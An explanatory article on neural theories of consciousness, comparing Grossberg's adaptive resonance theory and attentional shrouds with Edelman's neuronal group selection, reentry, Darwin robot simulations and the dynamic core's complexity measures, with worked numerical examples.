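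This process, called filling-in, is controversial. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1991 that the brain doesn't need to paint in a missing area, because it can ignore the absence of information. But some illusions are easier to explain with filling-in. When people look at certain patterns of black and blue arcs, they see a pale blue square, although the paper between the arcs is white. In Grossberg's model, the black arcs weaken the boundaries of the blue ones, so blue leaks out until it reaches the edge of the illusory square.

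The brain also has to separate the book from the ruler. Once red has filled the book's closed outline, the surface sends signals back that strengthen this outline and suppress copies of it at greater depths. The ruler's edges can then join up behind the book. V2 represents the whole ruler, and its exchange with the inferotemporal cortex lets the viewer recognise one long ruler instead of two short pieces. But V4 fills in only the book and the visible ends of the ruler, so the viewer knows that the ruler continues behind the book but does not see its middle.

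The surfaces in V4 now excite cells at matching positions in the posterior parietal cortex. These parietal cells inhibit each other over a wide area and excite the V4 cells that activated them. If the book has the highest contrast, this loop strengthens its surface and suppresses competing ones. The winning parietal activity takes the shape of the book and forms what Grossberg calls an attentional shroud. Its feedback makes the book look brighter, which fits experiments by Carrasco and colleagues on attention and perceived contrast. Once the surface and the shroud resonate, the viewer consciously sees the book.

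Grossberg's simulations of surfaces match what people report across many illusions, but this match is not evidence for the last step. *How the venetian blind percept emerges from the laminar cortical dynamics* acknowledges that its model is "insufficient" to represent the dynamics behind a conscious percept, because it has no shroud. If a model without a shroud can predict how a surface looks, the match supports boundary completion and filling-in but does not test the role of resonance.

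### Where the shroud came from

In 1999 Grossberg thought that V4 resonated with the inferotemporal cortex when a person consciously saw something. He recognised that V2's representation of a hidden object could presumably resonate too, even though people do not see hidden objects. Some further mechanism therefore had to make only the V4 resonance visible.

The shroud came from work on a different problem, which was how the brain avoids learning a face, a bird and a cloud as views of one object when the eyes move from one to the next. In models that Grossberg and colleagues published from 2009, a shroud stops a group of reset cells from firing while attention stays on one object. When attention moves, the shroud collapses, and the reset cells fire and clear the active category. Grossberg recounts that the link with seeing became clear only after this work. He had long predicted that conscious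 states are resonant and that visible qualities belong to surfaces, and the shroud provided a resonance that involved surfaces.

Chiu and Yantis used brain imaging to test part of this model. When people shifted attention, whatever they shifted it to, a brief signal appeared in the parietal lobe, like the one the reset cells would produce. This finding supports the shroud's role in attention and learning, but it gives much less support to its role in seeing, because the signal marked a shift of attention and not a difference between seen and unseen surfaces.

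In 1999 Grossberg argued that spatial and motor processes in the "where" stream are unconscious because they cannot resonate, but his later account of the shroud makes a "where" area essential for seeing. He reconciles these views by distinguishing two functions of the posterior parietal cortex. Its attention cells exchange excitation with V4 and can resonate, while its movement circuits work by subtraction and cannot.

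The meaning of resonance also changes. The thought experiment supports a resonance between an input and a learned expectation, which the input can fail to match. A shroud takes its shape from the surface in front of the viewer, so little could fail to match, and it can form around an object the viewer has never seen. This is an advantage in a theory of seeing, since people can see unfamiliar things. But it means the thought experiment does not support Grossberg's account of seeing in the way it supports his account of recognition.

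### Seeing is for reaching

Grossberg also offers a reason why consciousness evolved, which he sums up as "seeing is for reaching". The argument has four premises:

1. The signals from the eyes are noisy and incomplete.
2. Acting on them too early could be disastrous.
3. A resonance marks the stage at which a representation is complete and stable enough to act on.
4. That resonance makes the representation conscious.

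The blind spot shows that the signals are incomplete. Acting on them too early is dangerous, but so is acting too late. *The Embodied Brain of SOVEREIGN2* (Grossberg, 2019) describes a model of an animal in which sudden movement at the edge of vision can trigger a turn of the head. An animal that waited for a finished surface representation before reacting to a predator might not survive. The argument therefore works better for reaching and careful looking than for action in general.

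It's less clear that the resonance marks a surface as complete. V4 completes the surfaces of the book and the ruler's visible ends before they start to compete for attention. The ruler loses because its contrast is lower, not because its surface is less complete. Starting the loop from V4 instead of an earlier area keeps unfinished representations from guiding a reach. The resonance then selects among surfaces that are already good enough.

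This also ties seeing closely to attention. If the viewer sees only surfaces that resonate with a shroud, the ruler should vanish when all attention is on the book, yet most people would say they still see it. A 2012 model by Foley, Grossberg and Mingolla reduces this problem by allowing attention to cover several objects at once. But Boly and colleagues concluded that consciousness can occur without attention, and if they are right, an attentional shroud cannot be necessary for all seeing.

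The step to experience depends on the fourth premise. The first three require only a signal that delays an action until a suitable target is available, and such a signal could work without anyone experiencing anything. Grossberg writes that the conscious state gives the brain an "extra degree of freedom" to avoid acting too soon, but the resonance alone would provide that freedom. He could reply that the resonance and the experience are the same thing, so evolution selected both at once. But then the argument from action assumes that they are the same without giving any reason to believe it.

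The argument works better as an explanation of what people see. If the viewer saw the middle of the ruler as vividly as the book, the book would look transparent, and the viewer might think it sensible to reach through it. It is useful to see the surfaces a hand can touch and only to know about the parts behind them.

### Resonances that stay unconscious

Grossberg names two groups of resonances that never become conscious. One links the parietal and prefrontal cortex, and helps open gates in the basal ganglia that release suitable thoughts and actions. The other links the hippocampus with the entorhinal cortex. It stabilises learning in place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular place, and in grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places. Grossberg argues that these resonances cannot become conscious because they contain no feature detectors driven by the outer senses,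 such as sight, or by the internal senses that support emotion.

The parietal–prefrontal case is a problem for the argument about reaching. If an unconscious resonance can help choose which action to release, then controlling action through resonance does not always require consciousness. Grossberg can answer that choosing an action is different from marking a surface as a target, but he would still need to explain why only the second involves experience.

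The criterion has some support apart from the exceptions it handles. *Resonant Cholinergic Dynamics in Cognitive and Motor Decision-Making* observes that an active category carries no information about its features, while individual features have no meaning on their own. A resonance joins the two. A resonant state without sensory or emotional features would give the person nothing like redness, loudness or fear to experience. This plausibly explains why such a state would have no sensory content, but not why it could have no conscious content at all.

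In 1999 Grossberg left open whether all resonant states are conscious, and he gave no general rule for which ones are. He added the rule later, once he had models of resonances that he did not want to count as conscious, which suggests that it was at least partly meant to exclude them. Closer To Truth's *Grossberg's Adaptive Resonance Theory*, a summary on the website of a television series, now lists the rule as one of three "laws" of consciousness.

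Abstract thought is a difficult case for this law. In 1999 Grossberg proposed that inner thinking occurs when planning cells send expectations into working memory, perhaps in the prefrontal cortex, and start a resonance there. But like the release of an action, the thought that a plan will fail does not obviously need a sensory feature detector. Grossberg could say that such thoughts always come with inner speech, images or feelings, but people disagree about whether theirs do.

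The criterion would be easier to test if researchers first decided which cells count as feature detectors, based only on what those cells respond to. They could then look for a resonance that includes these cells but that the person cannot report, or for a conscious state that does not involve these cells. At present, researchers can too easily decide afterwards whether a resonance had the right features.

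Grossberg thinks that movement circuits, by contrast, do not resonate. To move a hand, the brain subtracts the hand's present position from its target position. If the hand is 10 centimetres along a table and the target is at 30, the difference is 20. This difference falls to zero as the hand arrives, so a perfect match leaves no signal to amplify. Grossberg uses this to explain why people with amnesia can learn a motor skill without remembering the practice, and why there are no "motor qualia". Yet people can feel where their arm is with their eyes closed, so he would have to attribute this feeling to a sensory representation of the body and not to the circuit that moves the arm.

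### Seeing without recognising, and imagining without input

Brain damage left a patient known as D.F. with visual form agnosia, an inability to recognise shapes. When Milner and colleagues asked her to report the angle of a slot, in words or with her hand, her answers bore little relation to the real angle. But when they asked her to put a card through the slot, she did it accurately, and her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it moved.

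In 1999 Grossberg attributed D.F.'s accurate reaching to circuits that lack resonant loops and therefore cannot support consciousness. In 2019 he instead attributed it to an intact surface–shroud resonance. On this later account, the damage prevented the feature–category resonance, so D.F. could see the slot but did not know its angle.

These explanations differ about what D.F. experienced. The first implies that the processing that guided her hand was unconscious, while the second connects it to conscious seeing. The second is also hard to reconcile with her reports. A shroud fits the shape of a surface, so if one supported her experience of the slot, she should have seen its angle. Her failure to report the angle would then have to come from an inability to use what she saw. This is possible, but the case gives little support to a theory that can accommodate either account of her experience.

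Imagery is difficult for a different reason. When someone imagines a red book, no book provides an input for the expectation to match. Grossberg proposes that an act of will can turn down the inhibition, which would let feature cells fire anyway and sustain a resonance with the category. But then consciousness does not require a match between expectation and input, and the resonance in imagery is only a loop that keeps itself active.

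An imagined book is also a poor target for reaching. If imagining its colour involves a surface–shroud resonance, the brain has marked a surface as a good target when there is nothing to touch. If it does not, some experience of colour occurs without the resonance that is supposed to support seeing. Grossberg's models partly answer this, because they require a separate voluntary signal to start a movement, so a person can imagine a book without reaching for it. However, that signal would also prevent a premature reach towards a real book, which leaves a smaller role for conscious seeing.

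## Edelman's reentry and the selection of neuronal groups

ART begins with cells that already respond to particular features, and learning sorts those features into categories. Edelman began at an earlier stage, with the newborn animal's unlabelled world and the differences in fine wiring between individual brains. The psychologist Karl Lashley pointed out these differences in 1947 but could not explain them. In Edelman's theory of neuronal group selection, these differences are the variation from which experience selects.

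Edelman's theory has three parts: selection during development, selection through experience, and reentry. The two kinds of selection give a brain its stock of useful circuits, and reentry coordinates circuits in different parts of the brain. All three act on neuronal groups, which are sets of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons. A group's borders shift as its synapses change and as different signals reach it.

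### Selection in development and experience

Genes do not specify every connection in a vertebrate's brain. Young neurons migrate, stick to their neighbours, send out fibres and withdraw some of them, and many neurons die. Edelman had earlier discovered an important class of proteins that make cells stick together. He argued that these proteins guide the growth of the brain, and that the brain's electrical activity influences where and when cells produce them. Chance events therefore affect the result, which Edelman called the primary repertoire. It is a large stock of groups of neurons that vary in their fine wiring within an overall plan common to the species.

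Experience then selects from this stock. As the animal behaves, some populations of synapses strengthen and others weaken, without major changes in anatomy. The selected groups respond more readily when similar signals arrive again, and make up the secondary repertoire.

Selection only works if several groups can do each job. Edelman and Gally call groups degenerate if they differ in structure but function similarly. Suppose three groups all respond to stripes, but one works best in dim light, another when the stripes move and the third when they are thin. An exact copy of the first group could replace it if it died, but would fail in the same conditions. Three different groups cover more conditions, which helps an animal that cannot know in advance what it will meet.

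Selection also needs a standard, since strengthening whatever happened to be active would not produce useful behaviour. Edelman's value systems provide this standard through inherited circuits that respond when something good for the animal has just happened. One of his examples is "seeing is better than not seeing". In a model, this means that when light strongly stimulates the centre of the retina, the synapses that were active just beforehand grow stronger. Movements that happen to bring an object into view therefore become more likely, even though the circuit contains no instructions for turning the eye towards a light.

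Edelman emphasised that no outside observer measures an error and feeds it back to the animal. But a value signal works much like a reward in trial-and-error learning. Although the animal finds its own way to succeed, evolution or a designer has to determine what triggers the signal, and so what counts as success. Edelman's contrast between selection and instruction is therefore less sharp than it sounds.

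### Two definitions of reentry

Edelman proposed that maps coordinate without a common code through reentry. In 1993 he defined reentry as ongoing, parallel signalling between separate neuronal groups, along large numbers of ordered connections, "in a bidirectional and recursive fashion". Recursive here means that selection in one map affects selection in the other, which in turn affects the first. Reentry could occur within a map, between maps, or along more complicated routes through the basal ganglia and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement.

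Edelman and Gally's 2013 definition is stricter. It requires two local populations of excitatory neurons that stimulate each other at the same time, though an individual neuron doesn't have to receive a signal back from the particular neuron it contacted. The requirement that the neurons be excitatory seems to exclude some routes Edelman allowed in 1993, since the basal ganglia and the cerebellar cortex send their output mainly through inhibitory neurons.

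The stricter definition also fits poorly with Edelman and Gally's suggestion, in the same paper, that long-range fibres might mainly contact inhibitory neurons at their destination. Firing in one area would then briefly quieten the other, and the two areas would oscillate. The fibres would still be excitatory, but the two populations would not be stimulating each other in any ordinary sense.

Both definitions exclude error-correcting feedback. In a thermostat, for example, someone has chosen the temperature setting, and the meaning of the signal to the boiler is fixed in advance. Reentry has no preferred direction and no predefined input or output, and its signals acquire meaning through experience.

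This clearly distinguishes reentry from a thermostat, but less clearly from processes in other theories of the brain. Edelman and Gally accept that researchers who write about "recurrent" or "top-down" and "bottom-up" signals often mean the same process. If so, other theories also include two-way signalling, and Edelman's proposal is distinctive because it says this signalling coordinates neuronal groups shaped by selection, without a central controller.

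### Two maps and one object

Edelman's minimal example is the classification couple, in which two maps respond to the same object in different ways and exchange signals. Suppose a visual map has one group for stripes and one for plain surfaces, and a touch map has one group for bumps and one for smoothness. Every link between the maps starts with a strength of 0.2 in both directions. As a simplification, a link gains 0.1 when the groups at both ends are active and loses 0.05 when only one is. An animal with these maps then comes across a striped, bumpy ball four times.

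| Link | Groups active | Strength at first | Strength after four encounters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stripes–bumps | Both | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Stripes–smooth | One | 0.2 | 0 |
| Plain–bumps | One | 0.2 | 0 |
| Plain–smooth | Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Next time, the animal sees the ball without touching it. The stripes group fires at strength 1 and sends 0.6 to the bumps group, which sends back 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the exchange continues, the stripes group's activity rises towards 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.56. With links stronger than 1, activity would grow without limit, which is one reason such networks need inhibition.

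Neither map contains a neuronal group for the ball, and no third map compares the other two. Experience has only strengthened links between responses that occur together. Because Edelman's theory has no equivalent of ART's matching test, a coincidence strengthens a link just as a real regularity does. Later experience has to weaken the mistaken link, or a value system has to stop it from strengthening in the first place.

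### Darwin III and Darwin IV

Edelman and his colleagues tested whether these ideas could work together by building a series of simulated animals called Darwin. Darwin III stayed in one place and had a movable eye and an arm with four joints. It could see contrast, feel light touch at the end of the arm and sense the positions of its joints. The team programmed its anatomy and its values but not its behaviour.

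Objects moved at random across Darwin III's field of view. At first its arm swung in many directions, but with practice it reached towards a target. An arm with four joints can reach the same point in many ways, so there is no single correct movement for a controller to calculate. Selection avoids this problem because any movement that works can be strengthened.

The team then showed 55 objects to Darwin III, with eight trials for each. It flailed its arm at some and not at others, which separated striped, bumpy objects from those that were smooth or had no stripes. Without the value circuits, its behaviour did not settle into a consistent pattern.

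The same team designed both the nervous system and the objects, which makes the sorting less impressive. Edelman acknowledged that these choices could have accidentally biased the result. The next model, Darwin IV, therefore controlled a real wheeled robot about a metre tall, with a camera and an electrically conductive snout. After touching several blocks, it learned to sort them by how much light they reflected, wherever they were placed. It too failed when the researchers interfered with its value circuits.

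Using a real room removed one source of bias, but the team still chose the robot's values. The robot learned which blocks to treat differently because contact with its snout triggered a value signal. Darwin IV therefore supports the claim that inherited values and selection are enough for simple categorisation, but not that brains categorise this way.

### Simulating figures and objects

Other simulations tested whether reentry could group the parts of a scene. In 1989 Olaf Sporns and colleagues moved a long bar across a model's visual field. Neuronal groups that responded to distant parts of the bar fired at almost the same time. When two short bars with a gap between them moved at the same speed, the distant groups no longer fired together.

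Sporns, Tononi and Edelman (1991), in *Modeling perceptual grouping and figure-ground segregation by means of active reentrant connections*, gave a model a harder task, in which several bars moved together as a figure against a background of bars moving at random. The neuronal groups responding to the figure soon began to oscillate together, even though each group's connections were much shorter than the figure. The coordination must therefore have spread from group to group.

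The model could also use timing to separate two patterns that overlapped in the visual field but moved in different directions. In one stretch of activity, the groups responding to the rightward pattern fired for about 10 milliseconds and fell silent, and then the groups responding to the other pattern began firing.

This depended on connections whose strength could change very quickly, amplifying any correlation that had begun to form. The correlations disappeared when the researchers disrupted the connections. The model's groupings also agreed with the Gestalt laws, psychologists' rules for which elements people see as belonging together, such as those that are close together or move together.

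In simulations, however, a network can separate a figure from its background without reentry, although reentry improves the separation. Supèr, Romeo and Keil (2010), in *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership*, did this with three layers of neurons, feedforward connections and inhibition from each neuron's surroundings. Supèr and Romeo (2011), in *Feedback Enhances Feedforward Figure-Ground Segmentation by Changing Firing Mode*, added feedback to a similar model. The neurons then switched from bursting about nine times a second to firing steadily, and they responded more strongly to the figure and more weakly to the background.

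Binding features across maps is harder. In 1992 Tononi, Sporns and Edelman simulated nine visual areas in separate streams for form, colour and motion. The model could tell apart two or more objects in the same scene, wherever they were, without any one area collecting the results. It also learned to move its simulated eye to preferred objects. But it was shown only a limited set of shapes, all the same size, and did not have to find them while moving around a room.

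### What happened when Darwin VIII lost its reentrant connections

Darwin VIII dealt with these limitations by putting a simulated visual system in a robot. Seth, McKinstry and colleagues (2004) described it in *Visual binding through reentrant connectivity and dynamic synchronization in a brain-based device*. According to the team's shorter report, *Visual binding, reentry, and neuronal synchrony in a physically situated brain-based device*, the simulated system had 28 areas, 53,450 units and about 1.7 million connections. A later patent, *Mobile Brain-Based Device for Use in a Real World Environment* (2009), describes the experiments in detail.

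Each unit represents a group of neurons. One number gives its firing rate and another its phase, which is its timing within a repeating cycle of 32 steps. If two units are d steps apart, their similarity in phase is

½[1 + cos(2πd/32)]

This is 1 for units at the same phase, 0.5 for units 8 steps apart and 0 for units 16 steps apart. A modifiable connection between two active units strengthens if their phases are very similar, weakens if they are only moderately similar and stays the same if they are very different. For connections leading to the value system and to the area that steers the robot, the change also depends on activity in the value system.

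The robot moved around a room with a pair of coloured shapes on each of two opposite walls. In one version, the target was a red diamond, which hung beside a red square on one wall and beside a green diamond on the other, so neither colour nor shape alone was enough to identify it. As the robot came close, a speaker near the target played a tone, and the robot had a built-in tendency to turn towards the sound. Training took 15 to 20 minutes and about 24 approaches. The researchers then switched off the tones.

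They ran 12 sessions, testing three versions of the nervous system, with the same overall anatomy but different fine wiring, on each of four targets. All three versions kept the target centred in view more than 80 per cent of the time, although its apparent size varied more than threefold as the robot moved. Units responding to the red diamond's colour and its diagonal edges shared a phase, which differed from that of units responding to the other object. In the value system, about 61 per cent of units joined the activity linked to the target, compared with 10 per cent for the other object.

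Seth and colleagues then cut excitatory reentrant connections between the visual areas, which made the system essentially feedforward. They boosted the output of V2 and V4 to make up for the lost activity. The robot tracked targets significantly less well, whether they made the cuts before or after training. The median correlation between the phases of different areas was 0.36 in the intact system, 0.21 when the connections were missing only during the test, and 0.17 when they were missing throughout.

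Darwin VIII is the best test of reentry among the simulations, because it measured behaviour with and without the reentrant connections. It still doesn't separate reentry from synchrony, since cutting the connections reduced both. It also doesn't rule out a feedforward solution, because a network with units for combinations such as "red and diamond" could identify the target without any exchange between areas. Darwin VIII had only two colours and two shapes to combine, so this solution would have needed few kinds of unit. The usual objection, that such units multiply, applies to larger sets of features. With 10 colours, 10 shapes and 10 directions of motion, a network would need 1,000 kinds of unit to cover every combination, compared with 30 for the separate features.

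These models bear on binding and categorisation, but none was a test of consciousness. The later dynamic core theory was an attempt to specify which reentrant activity is conscious.

### From two-way wiring to two-way signalling

The anatomy favours Edelman's theory at several scales. Some neurons in the upper layers of the cortex send fibres sideways for up to several millimetres, linking separate patches that respond to similar stimuli. On a smaller scale, Song and colleagues found that pairs of neurons in the rat visual cortex had two-way connections more often than expected by chance, and that these connections were stronger than one-way ones.

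Long fibre bundles that run both ways between two areas do not by themselves establish reentry, because fibres could leave one set of groups in the first area and return to a different set that has little to do with it. Edelman and Gally admit that researchers have not described in enough detail which neurons send signals along the long fibres within a hemisphere, or which neurons receive them. They hypothesise that, during development, growing fibres follow bundles coming the other way back to where those bundles began, which would tend to close the loops.

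Signalling is harder to study than wiring. *Towards neuro-inspired symbolic models of cognition* argues that reentry is so abstract that it has been hard to connect with experimental results, and that nobody has observed the underlying phenomena. Londei, Arena and colleagues (2026) come closer to observing them in *Neurons embedded in loop-like motifs act as central hubs for brain-wide integration*. They analysed recordings of 25,858 neurons in 71 brain regions, from 10 mice that turned a wheel to choose whichever of two images had the higher contrast.

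An algorithm searched for neurons that fired in the same order more often than chance would predict. The researchers were most interested in three-neuron sequences in which a neuron in one area fired first, then a neuron in a second area, then another neuron in the first area. They compared neurons in these loop-like sequences with neurons that took part only in other sequences across two areas.

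Neurons in the loops were much more likely to be hubs, with links to an unusually large number of other areas. This was true in all 38 areas with enough data, under both definitions of a hub the researchers tried. The result was less consistent for neurons with many links inside their own area, reaching significance in 12 of 31 areas under one definition and 20 of 38 under the other. Loops therefore seem to be associated particularly with communication across the brain, as Edelman's theory suggests.

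However, the sequences are not direct evidence of reentry. Londei and colleagues stress that neurons can fire in order without being directly connected. The first and last neurons in a loop are also different cells, and successive neurons can fire up to 200 milliseconds apart. A shared rhythm could produce such a sequence, though the researchers think the strong association with hubs makes this unlikely. Firing rate could explain part of that association, because the algorithm has more opportunities to detect both loops and links when a neuron fires often.

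The lateral posterior nucleus, a visual region of the thalamus, has two-way connections with the mouse's primary visual cortex. The two areas ranked 17th among pairs of areas for coordinated firing between two neurons, but only 148th for loop-like sequences. Two-way connections evidently do not guarantee frequent loops, at least during this task, which complicates arguments that rely on anatomy.

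### Whether neuronal groups are real units

Edelman regarded the existence of neuronal groups as his theory's central prediction and wrote that the theory should be discarded if that prediction failed. He thought that neurons in the cortex have too many local connections to act alone. A group would also survive the death of a few of its cells. He found it hard to imagine reentry between single neurons, because the branches of neighbouring neurons overlap so widely.

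Edelman found experimental support for the selection of neuronal groups in the touch maps of monkeys. The borders on these maps move after a nerve injury or repeated stimulation of part of the hand, but they stay sharp, at no more than one or two cells wide, even though the incoming fibres spread much further. Edelman expected that if experience selected neurons one at a time, the border would be a "salt and pepper" mixture. He also cited recordings in which neighbouring neurons in a cat's visual cortex fired in a common rhythm.

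Further evidence came from chemistry. In 1990 Edelman and his colleagues proposed that active synapses produce nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through surrounding tissue and alters the strength of nearby synapses. Several laboratories soon reported evidence for such effects. Such a signal could make neighbouring neurons change together even if they were not directly connected.

These findings make it likely that neighbouring neurons cooperate, but cooperation does not require separate groups. If every neuron influenced its neighbours a little, and distant neurons competed, a map could have sharp borders without being divided into groups within them. Edelman also made the prediction difficult to refute by allowing the borders of groups to move with the input and accepting that single neurons might occasionally be units of selection. To test the prediction properly, researchers would need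 to first define a group by its connections, then check whether its members gain or lose strength together as an animal learns.

### The dispute over neural Darwinism

Edelman's name for the theory, "neural Darwinism", attracted some of the harshest criticism. Francis Crick, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, mocked the theory in 1989 as "neural Edelmanism". In Darwinian evolution, successful organisms leave more offspring, which inherit their traits with some variation. Crick objected that Edelman's theory has no equivalent of a replicator, something that makes copies of itself.

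Edelman replied that critics had misunderstood selection. In his theory, experience strengthens some populations of synapses relative to others, and he said openly that this differs from the reproduction on which natural selection depends. But a successful neuronal group only becomes more active, whereas in the immune system, which had inspired him, successful cells multiply. Their descendants carry slightly altered versions of the antibody, and the cells with the best versions can multiply in turn.

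Chrisantha Fernando, Eörs Szathmáry and colleagues have developed this objection furthest. *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* (2008) defines a unit of selection as something that can replicate and has hereditary variation, a definition that neuronal groups do not meet. It describes Edelman's models as hill-climbing, a search that keeps making small improvements. Someone who climbs a hill in fog by always stepping upwards will reach the top of that hill but may miss a higher one nearby. A population that copies its best solutions can keep the originals and experiment with the copies, so it has a better chance of finding the higher hill.

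*Novelty and imitation within the brain* (2021) places neural Darwinism halfway between ordinary neural adaptation and true evolution. It discusses how brains might copy patterns of activity from one circuit to another, which would supply the step that neural Darwinism lacks. These proposals do not show that Edelman's neuronal groups copy patterns, only that neurons could.

*Function Forms from the Symmetry Between Order and Disorder* (2020) concedes that Edelman's theory is not a theory of evolution, but defends it by arguing that it needs only a varied repertoire from which an organism can choose. This seems right for perception, since reentry and value systems would work the same way if the theory had another name. The lack of copying matters more if the theory is supposed to explain how brains find solutions that were not in their original repertoire. Seth thinks Crick's jibe has lost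 force now that neuroscientists pay more attention to populations of neurons, but that change does not give the theory a replicator.

Crick did find some good ideas in Edelman's 1987 book. The Scientist's *University Briefs* reported that he singled out the proposal that connections do not change after they first form. Later findings count against that proposal. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* reports that experiments have confirmed selection among neurons and connections during development, but also that the developing brain gains and loses neurons in repeated rounds and that synapses turn over throughout life. This turnover gives experience a continuing supply of new connections to select from, which Edelman's single early round did not provide, but the successful connections are still not copied.

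## The dynamic core and the measurement of neural complexity

Darwin VIII could pick out a red diamond, but in Edelman's theory an animal can have an experience only if it also connects what it perceives now with what similar things have meant for it before. In *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire*, Edelman (1992) describes three developments in evolution that could have produced such an animal. The first linked the parts of the cortex that form concepts to the limbic system, structures deep in the brain that deal with emotion and bodily needs. The second was value-category memory, which depends on this link and groups the brain's perceptual responses by how its value systems reacted at the time. A rustle, a smell and a striped shape might be grouped together because all three once came just before a fright.

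Edelman thought that these two developments were necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. The third development was a circuit that connects value-category memory, through reentry, to the areas categorising the current scene. *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (3 of 6)*, an essay that quotes from Edelman's books, reports that he called this circuit the "key reentrant loop".

One of Edelman's examples is an animal in the jungle that hears a low growl just as the wind shifts and the light fades. No law of physics connects these events, but if a tiger appeared the last time they coincided, the animal's memory combines them into one threatening scene, and the animal runs. Edelman called such a scene the remembered present because the animal experiences the current moment in terms of its own past.

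Such a circuit would clearly be useful, but it is harder to see why it would need to involve experience, because simple conditioning can also teach an animal to run from a growl at dusk. Edelman answered that the circuit lets an animal combine many events, including causally unrelated ones, into a single scene and respond to all of them at once.

Edelman called awareness of such a scene primary consciousness. An animal that has only this kind is aware of things in the present but has no concept of itself as someone with a past and a future. Higher-order consciousness is awareness of being conscious, which Edelman thought requires some ability to use symbols and, in its full form, language. A dog smelling its dinner may have only primary consciousness, whereas a person who remembers last night's dinner and thinks about why they disliked it has both. Edelman held that higher-order consciousness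 is built on primary consciousness, so he had to explain primary consciousness first.

### The two parts of the hypothesis

A loop between memory and perception involves a huge number of neurons, and much of their activity never reaches awareness. Tononi and Edelman (1998), in *Consciousness and complexity*, proposed a way to tell which activity does. Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist, had worked with Edelman on the simulations of the visual cortex. Their proposal, the dynamic core hypothesis, does not pick out a special area or type of neuron. Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and complexity*, a review with the same main title, restate its two parts:

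1. A group of neurons contributes directly to conscious experience only if it belongs to a widely distributed cluster that becomes highly integrated within hundreds of milliseconds.
2. The cluster must also be highly differentiated, which means that it can enter a very large number of different states.

The dynamic core is a cluster of neuronal groups that interact much more strongly with each other than with the rest of the brain. Reentry integrates these groups quickly. The core's membership changes from moment to moment, so a neuronal group can fire in the same way at two different times but contribute to experience at only one of them.

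The timing in the first part fits Edelman's simulations reasonably well. In the model with nine visual areas, specialised neurons in different areas took at least 80 milliseconds to settle into a correlated pattern, which then lasted for several hundred milliseconds. People take up to 100 to 200 milliseconds to form a complete sensory experience. But many brain processes take about this long, including the feedforward sweep followed by a decision, so the agreement is not strong evidence for the dynamic core.

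### A photodiode and a camera

In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) uses two thought experiments to explain why consciousness needs both properties. In the first, a person sits in front of a screen and says "light" when it turns on and "dark" when it turns off. A photodiode, a simple light sensor, does the same job by beeping. Both can tell light from dark, but presumably only the person consciously sees the light.

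Tononi's explanation is that the photodiode has only two possible states, whereas the person's brain has an enormous number. The brain would enter a different state for every frame of every film ever made, so seeing a plain lit screen rules out far more possibilities than darkness alone.

A large number of states is not enough, though. In the second thought experiment, a digital camera has a sensor with a million photodiodes, each either on or off. The sensor has 2^1,000,000 possible states and could also enter a different one for every film frame. But the photodiodes do not affect each other, so cutting the chip into a million pieces would not change how each one works. The camera is differentiated but not integrated. By contrast, a person who looks at a red square cannot experience its colour separately from its shape, or the left half of the view separately from the right.

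These examples illustrate the hypothesis more than they support it. Besides having fewer states than a person, a photodiode has no memory, body or values, and under Edelman's theory of the remembered present, at least two of these differences would help explain why it sees nothing. The camera also lacks all three, so the fact that nobody thinks it is conscious does not show that lack of integration is the reason.

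The distinction helps explain why some active parts of the brain seem to contribute little to experience. The basal ganglia, for instance, receive signals from the cortex and return them through the thalamus, but through many parallel loops that interact little with each other. Tononi argues that such loops can influence the main cluster without joining it. This criterion is narrower than Edelman's 1993 definition of reentry, which included such loops.

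### Entropy, integration and complexity

To make the second part of the hypothesis measurable, Tononi and Edelman used a quantity that they had defined with Sporns in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994). It builds on entropy, which measures uncertainty about a system's state:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible state, and the sum runs over all the states. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die about 2.58 bits. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero because its outcome is certain.

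Integration measures how far the units in a system depend on each other:

I(X) = Σ H(xᵢ) − H(X)

The first term adds up the entropies of the individual units, and the second is the entropy of the whole system. If two coins land independently, each has 1 bit of entropy and the pair has 2, so their integration is zero. If they are glued together so that they always match, each still has 1 bit but the pair has only 1, so their integration is 1 bit.

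Neural complexity combines the two ideas by looking at subsets of every size:

C_N(X) = Σₖ [(k/n) I(X) − ⟨I(Xₖ)⟩]

The system has n units, k runs from 1 to n, and ⟨I(Xₖ)⟩ is the average integration of subsets with k units. If integration grew in proportion to subset size, every term would be zero. Complexity is high when small subsets are nearly independent but large ones are not. In a brain, this would mean that individual areas do different things while the cortex as a whole acts together.

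A simpler formula serves as an approximation:

C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | rest)

H(xᵢ | rest) is the uncertainty that remains about one unit when the states of all the others are known. This is the part of the unit's activity that is unrelated to the rest of the system. Subtracting this term for every unit from the system's entropy leaves the part that the units share.

Suppose three lamps are each on half the time. In one system, they switch on and off independently. In another, all three copy the same random signal. In the last, two lamps are independent and the third is on only when exactly one of the others is on. Engineers call the third lamp's state the parity of the other two.

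For the independent lamps, H(X) is 3 bits. Knowing the states of two lamps reveals nothing about the third, so each lamp still has 1 bit of uncertainty, and C(X) is 3 − 3 = 0. The copies have only two possible states, all on or all off, so H(X) is 1 bit. Any lamp's state determines the others, which leaves no uncertainty to subtract, and C(X) is 1 bit. The parity system has four equally likely states, so H(X) is 2 bits. The states of any two lamps determine the third, so again there is nothing to subtract, and C(X) is 2 bits.

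| System | Entropy H(X) | Integration I(X) | Approximation C(X) | Full measure C_N(X) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three independent lamps | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three copies of one signal | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two independent lamps and their parity | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Entropy alone would rank the independent lamps first, the mistake that the camera illustrates. Integration alone would rank the copies first, even though they have only two possible states. C(X) ranks the parity system first because it has more states than the copies and each lamp still depends completely on the other two. This dependence appears only when all three lamps are considered together, since the state of one lamp gives no information about any other single lamp.

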